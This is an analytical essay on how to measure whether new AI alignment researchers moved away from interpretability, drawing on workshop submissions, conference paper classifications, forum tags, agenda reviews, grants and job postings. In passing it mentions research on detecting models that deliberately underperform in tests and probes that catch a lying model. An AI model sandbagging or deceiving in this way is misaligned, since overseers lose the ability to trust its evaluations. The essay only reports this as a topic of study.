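It is harder to say when the workshop began to grow faster than machine learning as a whole, because the answer depends on the denominator. The last two submission deadlines, 22 August 2025 and 8 May 2026, fall on either side of the DeepMind post. Relative to the workshop's host conferences, all of the growth came after August 2025. But NeurIPS, which hosted the December 2025 workshop, is much larger than ICML. Dividing that workshop's 320 submissions by ICML's 12,107 for 2025 gives 2.6%, which puts most of the relative growth before the post. The workshop took place about midway between two ICMLs, so the average of their totals is probably a fairer denominator. That gives 1.7%, which puts most of the relative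 growth after August 2025.

By this measure, interpretability probably did grow faster after the calls of late 2025. Newcomers could still have followed the DeepMind team's advice, because the team had asked people to rework interpretability, not to leave it, and the workshop was a natural place to send pragmatic work. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited applications and evaluations as well as new methods and theory, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, said they had designed the programme to foster debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. The rise fits less well with the idea that newcomers heeded Nanda's advice in September 2025 to consider neglected subfields, but control and model organisms might have grown faster still, and the workshop's figures don't cover them.

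The three editions also differ in what people could submit and how easily. For 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) advertised an "Expanded Scope" that included replications, critiques, datasets, teaching materials and position pieces. If the 2024 edition was narrower, part of the growth to 320 comes from the broader scope. In 2026, the workshop allowed submissions of papers that ICML had already accepted or that NeurIPS was still reviewing, and its deadline was two days after NeurIPS's. Anyone who had just finished an interpretability paper for NeurIPS could therefore submit it to the workshop with almost no extra work.

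The 801 submissions mix topics chosen before and after the DeepMind post. Someone who started a project as soon as the post appeared had a little over five months until the workshop's deadline, which is enough for a short paper. But papers that ICML had already accepted must have been complete months before the deadline, and many of their authors had chosen their topics before the post appeared.

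### Manuscripts written by AI

The kind of submission also changed in 2026. Arditi and colleagues, who specialize in the subject, read some abstracts three times without understanding what the papers claimed. AI agents can now run experiments and write up the results, which makes it easier to produce something that looks like a paper.

One sign of this is that single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (about 192). Without them, submissions grew from 130 to 609, or 4.7-fold instead of 5.6-fold. Single-author papers thus account for a little over a quarter of the increase.

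This adjustment is crude in both directions. It removes genuine newcomers who have no mentor or collaborators, whom the calls were meant to reach, and it keeps any AI-written paper with two listed authors. If the comparison is with ICML, single-author papers should be removed from ICML's total too, because the boom is not confined to interpretability. According to a comment on the post by Arditi and colleagues, single-author papers at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* increased 13-fold in one year.

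Counting people instead of papers also corrects for people who submit several. According to Arditi and colleagues, people with several first-author papers at the same edition accounted for about 6% of submissions in 2024 and 19% in 2026, when one person submitted six. Given these percentages, the number of different first authors must have risen about fivefold, from just under 140 to roughly 700. Several hundred more people were listed as first authors of interpretability papers, so a few prolific people did not produce the boom.

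The organisers also measured AI writing directly with Pangram, a commercial detector, following a method that NeurIPS (2026) had used on its position paper track. Pangram splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75, and a paper's score is the percentage of its windows flagged.

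Arditi and colleagues found that AI writing had become more common with each edition, and that papers with one author or a repeat first author had more than average. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as best, had fewer than a quarter of their text chunks flagged. Rejected papers had the most AI writing. The organisers also removed 59 of the 801 submissions before review, each only after an organiser had read it and found an incomprehensible abstract or egregiously fabricated references.

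Pangram seems to be good at its narrow job of detecting AI writing. NeurIPS ran it on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on the social effects of computing held before ChatGPT's release, and none scored 50% or more. In a small test with ten passages, it flagged none that a language model had merely proofread or lightly copy-edited. But scores depend heavily on the size of the windows of text it analyzes. When the NeurIPS chairs cut them to about 100 words, the share of position papers scoring at least 90% dropped from 42.7% to 12.7%. A score of 100% means that Pangram found AI writing throughout the paper, not that AI wrote every word.

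More importantly for counting newcomers, the detector measures style. A researcher with weak English might do careful work for months and have a model write it up, and the paper would score high. A paper would score low if an agent did the whole project but a person wrote the text by hand. One also cannot tell from the score whether the author would have submitted anything without AI, which one would need to know to subtract the extra papers.

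Counts of accepted papers for 2026 aren't directly comparable with those for earlier years, because the workshop added virtual posters so that it could accept good papers beyond the roughly 200 that the venue had room for. AI has also affected the reviewing, which should remove the worst manuscripts. Pangram flagged 17% of the 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. For 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had both human and AI-generated reviews, Arditi and colleagues found that scores in the AI-generated reviews were 1.38 points higher on average.

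AI writing has spread well beyond interpretability, so comparing the workshop's submission counts with ICML's may remove some of the distortion it causes. In samples of about 1,000 submissions a year to its datasets track, NeurIPS found that the share scoring at least 50% for AI writing rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. The comparison would remove all of the distortion only if AI has inflated interpretability submissions and other submissions equally, which nobody has measured.

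### A falling share of safety papers

The main conferences give a very different impression. Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025 for *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 study of how far AI safety research deals with racism. According to an appendix, interpretability fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Agent foundations, theoretical work on the nature of agency, goals and reasoning, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

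Silva and Oduro used one version of the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to sort papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. They used a second version to recheck the safety and ethics papers, drop those where the concern was only a side note, and assign each remaining paper to a subdomain. That left 2,182 safety papers. They then ran Gemma 4, a model from a different family, on samples of the papers, and the two models agreed on the broad subdomain group 85% of the time. That agreement is high enough to detect a fall of 23 points, provided the errors did not change much over time.

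The definition of safety makes a larger difference than the choice of model. Silva and Oduro counted only work on highly capable systems as safety and put the robustness of narrower models under reliability. An earlier study by Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition and classed 1,882 papers as safety. Silva and Oduro's initial sorting put only 27% of those papers in the safety class. Interpretability's share could be quite different under the broader definition.

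The shares for 2020 and 2025, combined with the study's totals for the whole period, give the following counts.

| | 2020 | 2021–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 34 | 866 | 1,282 |
| Interpretability | 19 (55.9%) | 343 (39.6%) | 417 (32.5%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 23 (2.7%) | 8 (0.6%) |
| Everything else | 9 (26.5%) | 500 (57.7%) | 857 (66.8%) |

Interpretability's share in 2020 is an unreliable baseline because there were only 34 safety papers that year, so chance alone could move the share by about 16 points either way. The later drop, from 39.6% to 32.5%, is based on far more papers and is much harder to attribute to chance.

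The two calls involving Nanda cannot have caused any of this, because the conferences had received their 2025 papers before the 80,000 Hours interview came out that September, and the DeepMind post came later still. Wentworth's December 2024 call came too late for many of the 2025 papers, and he had not asked people to leave interpretability in particular.

Segerie's essay of August 2023 is harder to rule out as a cause. Much of the fall happened between 2020 and the middle period, but 580 of the 866 papers from that period date from 2024. If interpretability's share had stayed at 55.9% until the end of 2023, it would have had to drop to about 32% in 2024 to produce the period's average of 39.6%. The totals are therefore compatible with a sudden drop just after the essay, but also with a steady decline that began years before it. Silva and Oduro plan to release the label for each paper, which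 would let anyone split the 2024 papers by submission deadline. Some of those papers reported work that was already under way when Segerie published.

Even a sudden drop in interpretability's share of papers would not be good evidence that people had taken Segerie's advice, because other topics grew. Silva and Oduro attribute the change to the spread of chatbots, which brought a wave of papers on attacking language models, training them to behave and adding safeguards. Robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% of safety papers to 60%. Many of the people who wrote these papers had probably never considered interpretability, so its share could have fallen even if nobody had left it.

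The agendas that Nanda recommended barely appear at these conferences. Across all six years, Silva and Oduro found two papers mainly about control and three about model organisms. They found eleven on dangerous-capability evaluations, which Segerie had favoured. The sample excludes workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of this work appears. If a hundred newcomers had switched from interpretability to control, the counts might show a drop in interpretability papers but would probably not include the newcomers' work on control.

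### How the count can rise while the share falls

A count of the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", by contrast, shows growth. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers that five large conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. They found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The conferences also grew, but the topic's share of all their papers still rose from 0.11% in 2023 to 0.51% in 2025.

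These figures are consistent with Silva and Oduro's. In their sample, interpretability papers increased 22-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 19 to 417, while all other safety papers increased 58-fold, from 15 to 865. Interpretability's share of safety papers therefore fell, even though its share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 2.1%. The difference between share and count is more extreme for agent foundations, which Silva and Oduro describe as having almost disappeared. Its share of safety papers collapsed, but the number of papers rose from six to eight.

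The two studies also count different things. Silva and Oduro's category includes any work that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, while Khanbayov and Kurban counted papers that carried a particular label. The second count would rise if researchers switched from "interpretability" to "mechanistic interpretability" without changing what they do.

Khanbayov and Kurban also suggested that mechanistic interpretability might reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. Since their data stop in 2025, this is a rough forecast of what would happen if the latest calls had no effect, but it is too imprecise to use as the counterfactual. The range is wide, and when they tested their method for spotting topics about to surge, only 19 of the 71 topics it picked later tripled. A total of 250 papers in 2027 could mean that newcomers had heeded the calls or that the forecast was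 too high.

### Counting first-time authors

All of these series mix newcomers with people who have worked on an agenda for years. The calls mostly addressed newcomers, and including established researchers can hide a change in what newcomers work on. Suppose that established researchers write 300 alignment papers a year, half of them on interpretability, and newcomers write 100. If the number of newcomers' papers on interpretability falls from 50 to 30, interpretability's share of newcomers' papers drops from 50% to 30%, but its share of all 400 papers drops only from 50% to 45%.

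An analyst could separate newcomers from other researchers by finding each person's earliest alignment paper as first author and recording its agenda. This would count someone with six submissions once. It would take some work, because people share names and someone's first paper at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop may not be their first alignment paper. A more basic obstacle is that most workshops never publish the names on rejected submissions. Arditi and colleagues suggest publishing them after review, as the conference ICLR already does, so that authors take more responsibility for their work. This would also let outsiders count the newcomers whose submissions were rejected.

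Preprint counts avoid the problem of rejection, but the series was interrupted on 1 October 2026, when the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month (*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, October 2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Total submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026).

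The cap can change an agenda's share even though the total kept rising. Suppose 100 people each post one interpretability preprint a month and five others post six each, for a total of 130, while 200 people post one each on all other alignment agendas. Interpretability's share is 39%. The cap limits the five to ten papers between them, so the share falls to 35% although nobody has changed agenda. The effect would be smaller for teams, because a co-author can upload the next paper. People who write alone can't do this, and their numbers had grown fastest at the workshop.

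The cap also took effect in autumn 2026, just when newcomers who read the DeepMind post and began a fellowship in mid-2026 would have had drafts ready. Some of those papers may appear a month or more late, for instance if a mentor uploads the work of eight fellows who all finish together. A count of each person's first paper should be less affected than a count of all papers, since nobody can have more than one, but the analyst would still need to allow for the delay when using counts from the months around October 2026.

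## Forum posts, tags and annual reviews of agendas

Newcomers can post their work on a forum without waiting for peer review, so a change of agenda should show up in forum posts months before it reaches conference papers. The main forum for alignment research is LessWrong, where Segerie published his essay. Posts on the Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site for alignment researchers, also appear on LessWrong and share its tags. Posts can be counted by tag, but LessWrong created the tags to help readers find good posts on a topic, not to record every post.

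### Who applies the tags

Any LessWrong user can tag any post, including old posts and other people's. According to *Tagging FAQ*, applying a tag counts as a vote that the tag is relevant. Other users can vote for or against the tag's relevance, and those with more karma (points for well-received posts and comments) have stronger votes. The post keeps the tag as long as the vote total is positive, though staff occasionally overrule the vote, for example when they split one tag into two.

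The tags on a post from 2023 can still change. In *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*, staff suggested that users look for tags with surprisingly few posts and add the missing posts. Two analysts counting the interpretability posts from August 2023 may therefore get different totals if they count a year apart.

Taggers also choose which posts deserve a tag. The staff say nobody needs to tag a post that is low in quality or barely touches on the topic, so a newcomer's first write-up is probably more likely to go untagged than a famous researcher's essay. But the staff want six broad "core tags", including AI, on every post they fit. Dividing the number of interpretability posts by the number of AI posts therefore compares a selective list with a nearly complete one.

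LessWrong began using a language model to tag new posts because volunteers often took hours to tag one, as the staff explained in *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*. If the model applies the interpretability tag as well as the broad ones, that tag's counts from before and after the change are not comparable. A model that reads every new post will tag obscure ones that volunteers would have missed, so the interpretability count will rise even if no one writes more about it.

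On 22 August 2026, LessWrong had 1,493 posts tagged interpretability, 771 tagged AI control, 444 tagged AI evaluations and 345 tagged agent foundations. Interpretability made up 7.5% of the 20,017 posts tagged AI. These totals cover the site's whole history, so they don't show whether interpretability's share has been rising or falling. The tags are also too broad to track responses to some of the calls. LessWrong has no tag for pragmatic interpretability or for model organisms, one of the two subfields that Nanda suggested to people without a strong preference.

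### Building a monthly series

An analyst who wanted interpretability's share of posts for each month could proceed as follows.

1. Download every post on one date, with its tags, karma, author and publication date, and do all the counting from that copy. A second download a few months later would show how many tags users had added to old posts in the meantime.
2. Merge duplicates. The LessWrong and Alignment Forum versions of a post are one piece of work, and so are copies on other forums.
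3. Fix a list of technical agendas and keep only posts with at least one of their tags. The AI tag is too broad a denominator because it also covers policy, forecasts and chatbots. A post with two agenda tags can count as half a post for each, so that the shares add up to 100%.
4. Count first-time authors separately, as with papers. Some people will have published papers for years before their first forum post, so the analyst should check the names against paper databases.
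5. Count posts and karma separately. Posts show what people write about, while karma shows what readers like. Karma also depends on a post's age and on how busy the site was, so it is safer to compare agendas within a month than to compare karma totals between months.

The best precedents come from the Effective Altruism Forum, which has similar tags for causes such as animal welfare. *EA EDA* charts the share of posts on each of the ten most frequent topics in 2023, using a 21-day rolling average. An earlier analysis of every post then on the forum grouped the tags into cause areas and found that the mix had changed little since 2016, although the forum had grown enormously.

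That analysis had two problems that would also arise with alignment agendas. One reader pointed out that the result depended on how the author grouped the tags, since nuclear security could belong with catastrophic risks or with long-term risks. Global development also had only about half as many posts as each of the other causes, probably because organisations in that field publish reports on their own websites. Anthropic's interpretability researchers likewise publish much of their work on their own site, and it reaches LessWrong only if somebody posts a link.

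Tagging habits can change too. The average post on the Effective Altruism Forum had 1.6 topic tags in September 2014 and 3.9 in June 2023. When posts carry more tags, the share with any given tag tends to rise even if people write about the same things. Counting fractions of posts, as in the third step, removes much of this effect.

Nobody seems to have published such a series for alignment agendas. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) gives monthly figures for LessWrong's core tags. No core tag covered more than 30% of posts in 2021, but AI posts surged from April 2022, which is another reason to use shares of alignment posts rather than counts. *From Paperclips to Bombs* compares 884 posts under two AI tags from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, but it examines how people framed the risk, not which agendas they worked on.

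### Arguments about an agenda carry its tag

Even if every post were tagged perfectly, some would be arguments rather than research. LessWrong's list of posts tagged *Interpretability (ML & AI)* includes Segerie's essay against interpretability, another critical essay called "A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy", and a reply to the critics called "Against blanket arguments against interpretability". It also includes podcast episodes and one of Nanda's invitations to apply to MATS.

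A call to leave an agenda can therefore raise the agenda's share of posts while lowering its share of research. Suppose a month has 100 alignment posts, all of them research, and 30 are about interpretability. An essay then persuades five of the 30 interpretability researchers to switch to control, which leaves 25 interpretability projects out of 100. But the essay and nine replies also carry the interpretability tag, so the tag covers 35 of 110 posts. Interpretability's share of posts has risen from 30% to 32%, while its share of research has fallen to 25%.

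Karma exaggerates this further. Segerie's essay has 334 points, slightly more than the 327 points of six other posts from June and July 2025 on the same list combined. Critical posts tend to do well on forums. On the Effective Altruism Forum, those criticising effective altruism had the highest average karma and the most comments of any category. An analyst should therefore label each post as research, argument or announcement before counting, and use only the research posts to measure what newcomers work on.

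### What the Shallow Reviews can show

Another way to track agendas is to have people who know the field list them every year. Three Shallow Reviews have done this: *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* in 2023, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a project of the research firm Arb Research. For each agenda, the reviewers list some of the people involved, their recent work and usually an estimate of full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time.

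The reviews contain about 200 links for 2023, 300 for 2024 and 800 for 2025. In *Methodology*, the reviewers write, "We looked harder and the field has grown." Looking harder must account for most of the increase, because they put the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would have turned 200 links into fewer than 300 after two years. For 2024 they collected every Alignment Forum post but reviewed only the top 100 by karma and novelty. For 2025 they gathered more than 3,000 candidate links with software, used a language model to discard irrelevant ones and went through the rest by hand.

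In 2025 they also changed the top-level split from controlling models versus understanding them to "black-box" versus "white-box" work, and they describe the new taxonomy as specific to that year. The interpretability entries below are the ones that match best.

| Kind of work | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering networks | "80?" | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and related methods | no separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
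| Finding high-level concepts | "?" | 10–100 | 50–100 |
| How structure develops in training | 10 | "10+?" | 10–50 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | no entry | no entry | 30–60 |

(A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many simpler features, in the hope that a person can recognise what each one stands for.)

Interpretability doesn't seem to have shrunk in absolute terms after Segerie's essay, but it is hard to conclude much more than that. The 2024 entry for reverse-engineering was a catch-all that overlapped with related entries, and the same person can appear under several agendas. The FTE estimates for all the white-box entries in 2025 add up to between 384 and 934 people.

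The ranges are also too wide to detect a response to the DeepMind team's call. In the 2025 figures, pragmatic work could be anywhere from 13% (30 out of 230) to 38% (60 out of 160) of the combined pragmatic and reverse-engineering total. A later review could give the same ranges even if the pragmatic share had nearly tripled.

The estimate of 30–60 for pragmatic interpretability may actually belong to another category, "Other interpretability", whose entry has the same range and the same ten names. Two of those people, the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have work listed under "Other interpretability" but none under the pragmatic entry, so someone probably copied the details from one entry to the other. The pragmatic entry lists only three pieces of work. One is the DeepMind post, which came out on 1 December 2025, a day after the review's official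 period ended. "Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects" is listed under "Other interpretability" instead.

After publication, a reader from AE Studio pointed out that the section on the company's work also had three invented titles and a link to a critique that didn't exist. The reviewers have since replaced the titles. A paper on inoculation prompting, a training technique, still appears in two places with different first authors. These mistakes hardly affect a count of links, but they would matter to anyone using the review to identify which authors were newcomers.

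The reviews may also influence what they measure, since one of their purposes is to help new researchers choose a direction. The 2023 editorial included the low-confidence opinion that mechanistic interpretability "probably has its share of people by now", and the entry listed Segerie's essay among the critiques. A newcomer could easily have first come across his argument there.

### Counting people by organisation

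Stephen McAleese tried to count people more directly in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed 70 organisations doing technical AI safety work, with a category and founding year for each, and estimated their FTEs from staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. He called the final figure for each organisation "an intuitive guess". One can use his list to reconstruct interpretability's share by year, counting each organisation until the year it closed.

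| Year | Interpretability FTEs | All technical FTEs | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 264 | 15% |
| 2022 | 57 | 386 | 15% |
| 2023 | 65 | 522 | 12% |
| 2024 | 122 | 605 | 20% |
| 2025 | 122 | 604 | 20% |

Interpretability's share appears to jump by almost eight percentage points the year after Segerie's essay. But McAleese had only one staffing figure per organisation and used it for every year since the organisation's founding. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, therefore enters the data in 2024 with all 29 of its 2025 staff, and Anthropic enters in 2021, the year it began, with 40. The 2024 jump mostly reflects the founding of new organisations, so it doesn't measure which first projects newcomers chose.

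Each organisation also has only one category. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, and none of the 30 at Google DeepMind do, although they include Nanda's team. Moving Anthropic alone to another category would cut interpretability's share in 2025 from 20% to 14%. The table would stay the same even if everyone at DeepMind switched to or from interpretability.

McAleese's total for the whole technical field, 604, is well below the upper end of the Shallow Review's figures for white-box work alone. Double counting in the review probably explains much of the gap, and McAleese may have missed many people. One commenter noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards and suggested that he might be undercounting by a factor of 50–100%. Both sources' totals are too uncertain to reveal a shift of a few percentage points.

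### When the label and the work come apart

Labels are an especially unreliable sign of whether newcomers heeded the DeepMind team's call, because much of the work the team recommends falls outside its own strict definition of mechanistic interpretability but can still carry the old label. A newcomer who reverse-engineered circuits in 2025 and now tests whether a simple probe can catch a lying model has done what the team asked, but will probably still tag the result as interpretability. Whole teams keep the label too. When Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from seeking a full understanding of neural networks, he still called it the interpretability team. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, still calls the field "mechanistic interpretability" after its researchers have given up hope of finding one true technique and started over.

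People can also relabel their work without changing it. If mentors and funders become less keen on interpretability, a newcomer can describe the same sparse autoencoder project as model auditing or control. These categories already overlap. In July 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute posted an update on detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. They called it "White Box Control", LessWrong files it under interpretability, and the 2025 Shallow Review includes it in two of its white-box entries. A small change in which agendas are popular could change how such a post is classified.

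The effect on the figures is easy to calculate. Sensitivity is the fraction of true interpretability posts that have the interpretability label, and specificity is the fraction of other posts that don't have it. Then

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

If 300 of 1,000 alignment posts are really about interpretability, a label with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity will cover 255 of them and, by mistake, 35 of the other 700. The observed share is then 29%, close to the true 30%. If some authors start calling their interpretability work something else and sensitivity falls to 70%, the label will cover only 210 of the 300 posts, plus the same 35 others. The observed share falls to 24.5%, even though nobody has changed agendas.

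Errors in the other direction can hide this. If a lively argument about interpretability also leads to more posts being mislabeled as interpretability research, and specificity drops to 90%, the number of mistaken labels rises from 35 to 70. The observed share is then 28%, because the two changes almost cancel out. Even constant error rates make real shifts look smaller. At the original rates, a true fall of ten points would appear as eight.

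Someone who knows the error rates can work backwards:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second period, this gives (0.245 − 0.05) ÷ 0.65, or the correct 30%. But an analyst who assumed that sensitivity was still 85% would get 24.4% and conclude that people had left the agenda, lowering its share by more than five percentage points. The correction therefore needs separate error rates for each period.

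To get them, the analyst would write down one definition of interpretability, draw a random sample of posts from before the call and another from after it, and have people classify the posts without seeing their tags or dates. Each sample has to include posts without the interpretability tag, because any relabelled work would be among them. If 30% of posts are truly about interpretability, readers would have to classify about 330 posts from each period to find 100 that are. That would estimate sensitivity to within seven to nine percentage points, which is enough to detect a fall from 85% to 70% but not one from 85% to 80%. The readers could also sort the interpretability posts into pragmatic and ambitious work, which no existing tag does.

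## Grant applications and job postings

A grant application describes a project before anyone has done it, so it can show a newcomer's choice of agenda months before a post or paper does. But funders usually keep applications private and publish only their awards, which also depend on the funders' preferences. Job postings reflect what employers want, so a lab may advertise five jobs in AI control even if no newcomer has lost interest in interpretability.

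### How awards can mislead

Suppose that 120 newcomers apply to a fund, 60 of them with interpretability projects, and the fund accepts a third of each group. The table compares that round with two possible later rounds. In the first, the same people apply, but the fund halves its acceptance rate for interpretability projects only. In the second, half of the interpretability applicants heed a call to leave the area and don't apply, but the fund still wants 20 interpretability projects, so it accepts two-thirds of those who remain.

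| | Interpretability applications | Other applications | Interpretability awards | Other awards | Interpretability's share of applications | Interpretability's share of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original round | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Funder loses interest | 60 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 33% |
| Applicants lose interest | 30 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 33% | 50% |

Someone who saw only the awards would misinterpret both later rounds. The fund could prevent this by publishing its acceptance rate for each agenda, without releasing any rejected proposals. For example, ten awards at an acceptance rate of one in six mean 60 applications.

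The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, raised its bar at the end of 2022 because it had less money available. Bergal (2023) estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. If 40 of every 100 grants had been for interpretability, and 20 of the 28 excluded grants were among them, interpretability's share of awards would have dropped from 40% to 28%. That drop would have happened months before Segerie published his essay, but someone comparing 2022 with 2024 would have attributed it to the essay.

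### What the funders publish

The LTFF was a natural funder for a newcomer to apply to. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $42,000. The grants are listed in EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which anyone can download. It has 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025, including those of sister funds for causes such as animal welfare. Users can filter them by fund, date, recipient and size but not by agenda, so an analyst would have to read the descriptions and sort the grants by hand.

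Only totals are available for applications. According to Bergal's figures, the LTFF received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Monthly applications had grown more than 2.5-fold before the first call, which is another reason to compare shares instead of counts.

The series also ends there, because the LTFF is closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that almost all of its applications have gone, with the applicants' consent, to a new platform called Lightcone Commons. An old proposal could therefore look like a new one from 2026. Even in normal times, according to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, applicants answer the same questions on slightly different forms for five funders. Adding up those funders' totals would count such a person five times.

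The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly supports organisations. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the recipients of $34.33 million but not the unsuccessful applicants, and it gives nearly every grant's purpose as "general support". *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outsider's classification of the 89 recipients based on their websites, gives only a range for AI funding, from $28.2 million to $30.6 million. Splitting that money by agenda would be much harder, since recipients such as MATS, which received $289,000, have fellows working on many agendas. The agenda is clearer for the $258,000 that went to research led by John Wentworth, but he is not a newcomer.

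Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. It listed 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Because it usually finds its grantees through its own research, most of its awards are weak evidence of what people would have proposed unprompted.

Applications to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) might be the best unpublished baseline for measuring the response to the late-2025 calls to leave crowded agendas. The request offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, and asked for a 300-word expression of interest by 15 April 2025. It was described as partly an experiment to learn about demand, and it told people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept the money. The areas are much narrower than the tracks on MATS's general form. For example, practical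 applications of model internals, methods for finding the features that a network represents, and control evaluations are separate areas. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published how many people applied in each area.

Even those numbers would partly reflect the funder's preferences. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite areas, marked with a dagger those where it would set a high bar, and advised anyone choosing between areas to avoid the daggered ones. Practical applications of model internals had a star. The daggered areas included designing more transparent models, which is close to what Gao's group does, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, where some of the work Wentworth wanted might have fitted. So an applicant undecided between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability had a financial reason to propose the pragmatic project more than seven months before the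 DeepMind team's post. People could also submit several expressions of interest, so an analyst would need to count applicants as well as submissions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published more about demand. Its Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025, and *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) welcomed people just beginning to explore the field. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The announcement links to a full list of awards and mentions fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science, but it doesn't break down the applications by research area. One award went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, for work on making the training of AI models more predictable. Silverstein is a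 theoretical physicist, the kind of background Wentworth was looking for. But we would need to know how many physicists applied, and how many would have applied a year earlier, to tell whether they had become more interested in alignment.

A second round could have supplied a comparison. The announcement said one would open in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the institute chose its priorities deliberately. A later round with different priorities would therefore have attracted different proposals even if applicants had ignored calls to leave crowded agendas.

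### Proposals that anyone can read

Manifund, a platform where applicants post proposals publicly and donors choose which to fund, is the main exception to the secrecy around grant applications. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 234 grants worth $6 million in 2025. Unsuccessful proposals stay visible, including several that have raised $0. An analyst could therefore track proposals for each agenda over time, whether or not they were funded.

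Manifund's labels wouldn't be enough for this. One proposal, for a website where people and AIs race to solve puzzles, has the labels for technical AI safety, AI governance and the Long-Term Future Fund. Someone would have to read each proposal, as with forum posts. They should also set aside awards by "regrantors", people to whom Manifund gives a budget to spend as they see fit. Manifund lists these awards by regrantor and date, but a regrantor may have approached the recipient first.

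A newer platform, grantmaking.ai, held a $1 million round in the summer of 2026. The round offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project and invited career changers to apply. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* said that applications would be mostly public. The priority deadline was 13 July, seven months after the DeepMind post, so applicants had time to read it and change their plans. The organisers set aside $100,000 for the platform's best commenters to give away, which left enough for 18 to 180 direct awards.

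However, that round was the first, and its reviewers had their own preferences. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026), one reviewer, Gavin Leech, was looking for critiques, evaluations and "weird maybe-cool ideas", among other things. Public applications also leave out people who don't want their colleagues to see them rejected, and beginners may mind this more than established researchers.

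*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed publicly announced funding for each agenda, but gave precise amounts mostly for the small ones. It listed $74,000 for Simplex, a group applying ideas from physics to interpretability, but only "N/A. Millions." for reverse-engineering networks as a whole. According to *Methodology*, the reviewers dropped the funding figures in 2025, so the 2024 figures can't be compared with a later year's.

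### What a job board counts

The 80,000 Hours job board covers a longer period than most of these sources. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses the board's AI safety and security postings from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026, about 100 a month, using data supplied by the board's staff. That period runs from five months before Segerie's essay to three months after the DeepMind post. The analysis deals with the skills that employers want, but someone could sort the same postings by agenda.

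Staff at 80,000 Hours check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations, take suggestions from experts and the public, and pick the roles they think best for the board. 80,000 Hours says this normally takes less than a minute per job for familiar employers and kinds of role. If staff add a new interpretability company to their list, interpretability's share of postings can rise even if no employer has changed its hiring plans.

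Listings can also disappear for reasons outsiders don't know. Conor Barnes, who leads the board, once removed Manifund's opportunities after reading news about it and did not announce the decision. Barnes has also said that the board selects roles for people who expect AI to transform the world in the coming years, including jobs that mainly build useful experience. An analyst would have to exclude those jobs from a count of alignment vacancies. A log of changes to the board's employer list and selection rules would help more than any statistical correction.

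*AIS Hiring Snapshot* takes 69 roles directly from employers' hiring systems, which avoids selection by curators. But it can cover only employers whose systems allow this, which introduces a different selection bias. It keeps Anthropic separate because most of Anthropic's vacancies aren't safety jobs. Studying a trend would require repeating the snapshot with the same employers each time.

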